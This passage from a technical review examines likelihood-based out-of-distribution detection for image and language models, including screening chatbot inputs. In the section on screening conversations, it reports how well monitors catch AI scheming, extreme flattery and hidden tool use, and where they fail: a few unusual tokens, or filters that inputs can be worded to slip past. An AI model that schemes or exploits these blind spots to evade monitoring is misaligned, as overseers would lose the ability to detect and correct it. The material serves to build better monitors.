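When the unfamiliar images are more complex, plain code length is close to perfect, so a correction can do little except make it worse. Regret loses some accuracy. The complexity score loses far more, because CIFAR-10 images have both longer codes and larger compressed files than house numbers, and subtracting the file size removes the difference in code length that separates them. Random noise is an extreme case. Under the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, noise takes only 1.86 bits per dimension more than a photograph, compared with 5.33 under Glow. The compressed file size increases by more than the VAE's code length, so the complexity score ranks noise as more ordinary than photographs,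 with an AUROC of 0.032.

Turning an image upside down leaves its pixel values unchanged and barely affects its complexity. On upside-down images, only restoration error does noticeably better than guessing, and its AUROC drops to 0.505 on mirror images. CIFAR-100 is nearly as hard, with an AUROC of 0.569 for DoSE and 0.520 for code length. Some operators would not want an alarm for an upside-down image, but many detectors are meant to detect new kinds of object. The better results on CIFAR-100 came from densities or distances computed on pretrained features.

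The CelebA column shows why scores from different papers should be compared with caution. DoSE scores 0.976, 0.546 and 0.432 on nominally the same pair. Plain code length varies similarly, from 0.914 to 0.496, so much of the difference must come from the models or image preparation rather than from DoSE. Results on mirrored faces also differ widely. Morningstar and colleagues reported 0.945 for DoSE with curves and 0.985 with the boundary, whereas Graham and colleagues got 0.499 with the boundary.

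### Do the results carry over to other models?

None of these methods trains on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. But SVHN has been the standard test since 2018, and a new score that failed on it would have been hard to publish. Researchers could therefore have selected their methods partly because they worked on this pair, without tuning any setting on it. Tests by other groups, on models the inventors didn't choose, are a useful check.

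The ensemble score of Choi and colleagues, which penalises disagreement between models, originally had an AUROC of 1.000 on SVHN but did far worse in reruns. Graham and colleagues got 0.060, Morningstar and colleagues 0.143, and Bomatter and colleagues 0.332. Bomatter and colleagues found that their five models disagreed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones.

The background model of Ren and colleagues worked poorly with VAEs. Xiao and colleagues corrupted the training images at three rates and kept the best one, but the likelihood ratio scored only 0.265 on SVHN, compared with 0.931 for the original PixelCNN++. They suggest that a VAE's narrow hidden layer smooths out the background, which leaves little contrast between the main model and the background model.

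DoSE replicates better on SVHN, with 0.964 and 0.802 in the two reruns. Other groups still need to run comparable checks on restoration error, Signal in the Noise and the circuit test.

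## Text models and the screening of deployed inputs

Nearly all the inversions described so far involve small images. Language models also give every input a probability, so an operator could use one to screen the messages people send to a chatbot. Text is easier than images in one respect, because it consists of discrete symbols and needs no grid. But texts vary greatly in length, and a longer text usually takes more bits whatever it is about.

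Most language models are autoregressive, like a PixelCNN, so the code length of a text is the sum of the code lengths of its T tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers usually divide this sum by T and report the perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(code length / T)

A text of 50 tokens with a code length of 200 bits takes 4 bits per token, so its perplexity is 2^4 = 16. On average, the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones. Perplexity ranks texts in the same order as bits per token. Two models that split the same text differently get different token counts, so their perplexities are not directly comparable.

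### What gives a text a short code

If code length is not divided by T, differences in text length can dominate the score. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) treated posts from internet discussion groups as in-distribution and short extracts from film reviews as out-of-distribution. Total code length under Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.008 because the extracts were much shorter than the posts.

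Dividing code length by the number of tokens, T, can make short texts rank as more unusual than long ones, because the first tokens of a text have little context to help predict them. Suppose the first token takes 10 bits and each later one takes 4. A text of 5 tokens then averages 5.2 bits per token, a perplexity of 37, while a text of 100 tokens averages 4.06, a perplexity of 17. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that the perplexity of well-written sentences fell as length increased, and that it varied widely among sentences of fewer than 25 tokens. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives an extreme case, in which putting a long run of nonsense words before a Chinese sentence lowered the perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85.

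Repetition also lowers the average code length per token, which makes repetitive text the closest counterpart of an image with a plain background. Suppose a text has 30 tokens at 5 bits each, and a four-token phrase is added five times. If the phrase takes 28 bits the first time and 4 bits each time after that, the total grows from 150 to 194 bits, but the average falls from 5 to 3.88 bits per token, and the perplexity from 32 to about 15. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama 3.1 8B to score text from models whose internal workings the researchers had altered, and found that highly repetitive, incoherent answers could have low perplexity.

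Common wording has the same effect, and the evidence here partly supports the long-code position. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the perplexity of statements under OLMo, a language model with public training data, was highly correlated with how often their short word sequences occur in that data. This is more direct than most of the image evidence because it checks code lengths against the contents of the training set. But the counts measure familiar wording, which a text on an unfamiliar subject can also have.

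### Images and speech under a text model

If a short code meant that an input resembled the training data, a model trained on text should compress images and sound badly. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested this on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, grey image patches from ImageNet and recorded speech. They split the data into 2,048-byte pieces and encoded them using each model's predictions. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the model. The figures for LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor, are for whole files.

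| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |

Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it beat the image format PNG, which reached 58.5 per cent on the images, and the audio format FLAC, which reached 30.3 per cent on the speech. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 and 16.4 per cent.) Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the model picks up the statistics of the data from its first bytes and uses them to predict the rest, much as a universal code would. The small transformer can't do this and more than doubles the size of the images.

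A model can compress a kind of data it never trained on into a code that is short by the standards of a specialised compressor. Chinchilla still uses almost six times as many bits per byte for images as for Wikipedia, so ranking inputs by code length would place the images as more unusual, and this is not a likelihood inversion. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so it may compress Wikipedia better than it would other text.

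A score that subtracts compressed size, like that of Serrà and colleagues, would lose more separation. With LZMA2 as the compressor, images score 164 percentage points above Wikipedia under the small transformer, but only about 5 points above it under Chinchilla. If a model adapts to almost any input, out-of-distribution inputs have little excess code length by which to detect them.

Later work supports the finding that large text models can compress unfamiliar kinds of data, but casts doubt on their advantage over specialised audio compressors. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, tested Llama 2 on music, speech, birdsong and sound effects. It compressed worse than FLAC on all but two datasets, both stored at 8 bits per sample. Neither was LibriSpeech, on which Delétang and colleagues had reported a win. Llama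 2 7B still made the audio smaller on every dataset in their main comparison, though it saved only about 7 per cent on 24-bit music. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, found that small transformers fail to beat standard compressors on types of data missing from their training.

### Changes of style and changes of topic

An operator of a text model is more likely to receive an unfamiliar kind of text than an image encoded as text. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish two kinds of shift. In a background shift, the domain or style changes but the task stays the same, as when a model trained on film reviews receives business reviews. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class missing from training, such as a new category of news.

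They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on each familiar dataset and used its perplexity as the score. For comparison, they fine-tuned a classifier and treated low confidence in its answer as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The table shows some of the AUROCs. In MNLI and RTE, the task is to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
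|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| Five news categories | 36 other categories | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia entry | Ten other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| MNLI | MNLI with a phrase added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| MNLI | Near-identical sentences with an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 |

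Perplexity won on 11 of the 12 background shifts and lost on both semantic shifts. This resembles the image results, where code length responds strongly to texture and noise but hardly at all to a new kind of object. The last two rows show likelihood inversions as severe as CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and repetition explains them. In the antonym pairs, the second sentence repeats almost all of the first, so most of its tokens are easy to predict.

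Some well-known results on text use the perplexity of a model's output given its input, not the perplexity of the input itself. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested this score on a summarisation model trained on BBC articles. The AUROC was 0.909 on Reddit posts but 0.424 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where output perplexity tended to be slightly lower than on BBC articles. For a translation model trained on English and French sentences, the AUROC was 0.343 on text about information technology and 0.359 on subtitles.

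*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments. It reproduced the summarisation result, with an AUROC of 0.417 on CNN and the Daily Mail, but not the translation inversions on technology and subtitles, where the AUROC was 0.913 for both sets. The new translation model had the same basic architecture but was trained for 100,000 steps instead of 2 million, among other differences, so the earlier inversions may have depended on the training. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that output perplexity works better for translation because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries. High perplexity for a summary may only mean that the model had several acceptable ways to continue.

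They also tested input perplexity on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on the Pile, a broad collection of text. The AUROC was 0.992 for tweets, 0.895 for articles about long Covid and 0.859 for clinical notes, but only 0.651 for posts from the forum 4chan and 0.483 for companies' annual reports. On average, perplexity did better than three methods that measure distances between internal features. Plain code length is therefore a better baseline for text than for images, although it misses some sources entirely.

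### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many operators adapt a general language model to a specialised task by fine-tuning it, so they already have two codes. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use both:

score(x) = log₂ p_base(x) − log₂ p_tuned(x)

The score is a text's code length under the fine-tuned model minus its code length under the base model. Fine-tuning shortens the code for text similar to the fine-tuning data, so such text scores lower than other text. The base model provides a second code, for ordinary language in general, and approximates the distribution of unfamiliar messages better than PNG approximates that of unfamiliar photographs.

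With the discussion posts as the familiar set, the ratio raised the AUROC for film-review extracts from 0.008 to 1.000. This pair is easy for other methods too. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, detected such changes of domain almost perfectly from distances between a pretrained model's features, without using code length. CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, is a harder test because the unfamiliar requests are also addressed to the assistant, but for things it doesn't handle. The ratio scored 0.917 on this set, compared with 0.821 for plain likelihood.

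The ratio did worse than plain likelihood on spam text messages, scoring 0.866 against 0.960. These messages often contain misspellings, which have long codes under the base model too, so subtracting that model's code length removes part of the signal. On spam emails from the Enron collection, which look more like ordinary language, the ratio scored 0.991 and plain likelihood 0.721.

Short questions are also hard to screen. If fine-tuning saves 0.3 bits per token on familiar text, a 300-token post gives 90 bits of evidence but a 10-token question gives only 3. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used a model fine-tuned for mathematics, the ratio computed on questions alone scored 0.130 against a set of general-knowledge questions. A lack of evidence would push the score towards 0.5, so the two models must also have differed systematically on the mathematics problems.

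Scoring the fine-tuned model's generated answer conditional on the question raised the figure to 0.751. But with a model fine-tuned for law, the same score gave 0.131 on those general-knowledge questions, while the ratio for the answer alone gave 0.888. An operator would need to test these variants on each model before relying on one.

### Screening conversations

It's hard to say which inputs are in-distribution for today's chatbots. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers often keep the training data secret and that training has several phases. A text can be common in the data used to train a model to predict words but absent from the smaller set used to train its behavior.

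Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set. Each monitor combines a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, with one or more OOD scores. One score is the perplexity of the conversation under a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations. Another is the Mahalanobis distance under a Gaussian fitted to the guard model's internal features, which is closely related to a code length for those features. They set the threshold so that 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations raise an alarm, and choose the weight on the OOD scores without using unfamiliar data.

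The next table gives the percentage of bad conversations that monitors built on Gemma 2 9B caught. The average covers seven kinds of failure that were missing from training.

| Monitor | Extreme flattery | Scheming | Hidden tool use | Insecure code | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 49.9 | 37.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| With perplexity | 58.6 | 45.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.1 |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 53.8 | 47.7 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 44.8 |
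| With both | 59.9 | 51.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 45.7 |

The improvement is modest. In another family of models, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and added OOD scores did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger. Perplexity helps most when the whole reply is odd, as with extreme flattery. It fails when only a few tokens are unusual. In a 500-token conversation where the other tokens average 3 bits, ten tokens of 12 bits each raise the average only to 3.18 bits. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar problem with averaged features, and improved detection by learning which tokens to weight most heavily.

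Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, go further and treat harmful prompts in general as OOD. They fit a density to features that describe how a prompt's embeddings sit among those of safe prompts. At a setting that catches 95 per cent of a set of offensive posts, their detector flags 2.0 per cent of safe prompts, compared with 75.2 per cent for the best competing method. But the safe and harmful texts in these tests come from different collections, so a detector could score well by distinguishing social-media posts from chatbot instructions, regardless of harm. A harmful request in ordinary language may not be unusual, and people who know that a filter uses perplexity can word their inputs to pass it.

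### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Most of these tests use large samples of unfamiliar inputs, but in live traffic such inputs may be very rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 90 per cent of OOD inputs while falsely flagging 1 per cent of familiar ones. Out of a million inputs:

| | OOD | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |

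Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about 0.9 per cent. In general, if a fraction π of inputs are OOD, the detector catches a fraction d of them and it falsely flags a fraction f of the rest, the share of correct flags is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

This is a very good detector by the standards of the research literature. If the familiar and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, the OOD scores average 3.6 standard deviations higher and the AUROC is about 0.995. The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare OOD inputs are, so it doesn't reflect the problem.

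Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the flags correct but misses more OOD inputs. For half the flags to be correct while the detector still catches 90 per cent of OOD inputs, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009 per cent. With the same bell curves, a threshold that strict catches only about 45 per cent of OOD inputs, and only a third of the flags are correct. The threshold is also hard to set. Hyndman and Frazier's rough guide is that at least ten familiar inputs should lie beyond it, which here requires a sample of more than 110,000.

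Running a second test on the flagged inputs can take less work. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its errors were independent of the first test's, 81 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain. Two scores that both respond to length or complexity would not be independent, so the second test should use different information, such as a human reader's judgment or another model's features.

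Even when most flags are wrong, their number can be informative. The detector raises about 101 flags, give or take 10, in 10,000 inputs. If the share of OOD inputs rises to 1 in 100, it raises about 189. The operator can then be confident that the traffic has changed, although more than half the flags are still false.

### Setting the threshold

A two-sided threshold, which also flags codes that are too short, has to divide the permitted false alarms between the two tails. If a total false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is split evenly, the detector in the example would catch about 85 per cent of inputs with long codes instead of 90 per cent. It would also catch 85 per cent of inputs whose codes are too short by the same amount, almost all of which the one-sided test misses. The two-sided threshold is a good choice if likely faults include repeated text, blank images or dead sensors, but a poor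 one if unusual inputs almost always have long codes, as in most tabular data. Because real code lengths are often skewed, each limit should be set from the tail probabilities on its own side, not at a fixed distance from the mean.

For text, a single limit on perplexity also flags short familiar inputs more often than long ones. Suppose familiar tokens take 4 bits on average with a standard deviation of 4, and their code lengths are independent. A limit of 5 bits per token would flag about 21 per cent of familiar inputs with 10 tokens, but practically none with 400. Setting separate limits for different length ranges would keep the false-alarm rate roughly even.

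Live traffic also changes. If an operator sets a one-sided limit on held-out training data to give 1 per cent false alarms, and the code lengths of ordinary traffic later rise by half a standard deviation, the limit will flag about 3.4 per cent of that traffic. Recalculating the limit from recent traffic brings the flagged share back to 1 per cent, and if only 1 input in 10,000 is OOD, those inputs barely affect the calculation. But the flagged share then stays at 1 per cent even when the traffic as a whole drifts, so the operator also needs a fixed reference sample to detect drift.

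Such drift is often too small to see in one input. A shift of half a standard deviation amounts to five standard errors in the average of 100 independent inputs, so a batch test would find it easily. The same average is useless for finding a single stray input, because one input 3.6 standard deviations out moves it by 0.036 standard deviations, while chance alone moves it by about 0.1. Batch tests therefore suit an operator who wants to know whether a camera has failed or a new group of users has arrived, but not one who has to block individual requests.

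### Unusual inputs that a model handles well

Code length can correctly flag an input as OOD without indicating whether the model will make a mistake on it. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then tested it on business reviews. Perplexity separated the two kinds of review almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987, but the classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews (94.4 per cent against 93.8). When they trained on SNLI and tested on RTE, both sets of sentence pairs, perplexity was about as good a detector (0.946), but accuracy fell from 90.1 to 67.5 per cent.

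Familiar inputs can also cause errors. The classifier trained on MNLI got about 15 per cent of new MNLI examples wrong, and a perfect OOD detector would have let all of those through.

Feng and colleagues tested how often harmless but unfamiliar inputs are flagged by translating safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9 per cent, and adding the Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4 per cent. Including 20 Swahili conversations when fitting the distance reduced this to 7.6 per cent, with almost no loss in detecting bad conversations. An operator can thus remove most false alarms on a given kind of input by adding a few examples of it, once someone has checked that the model handles such inputs well.

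Unfamiliarity and error are somewhat connected. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested probes that classify statements as true or false from a language model's internal features. The probes became less reliable as rewording made the statements less like the training data. Ren, Luo and colleagues tried to predict the quality of individual summaries and translations. Output perplexity predicted quality reasonably well on familiar inputs but less reliably on unfamiliar ones, where combining it with an OOD score based on the model's features worked much better.
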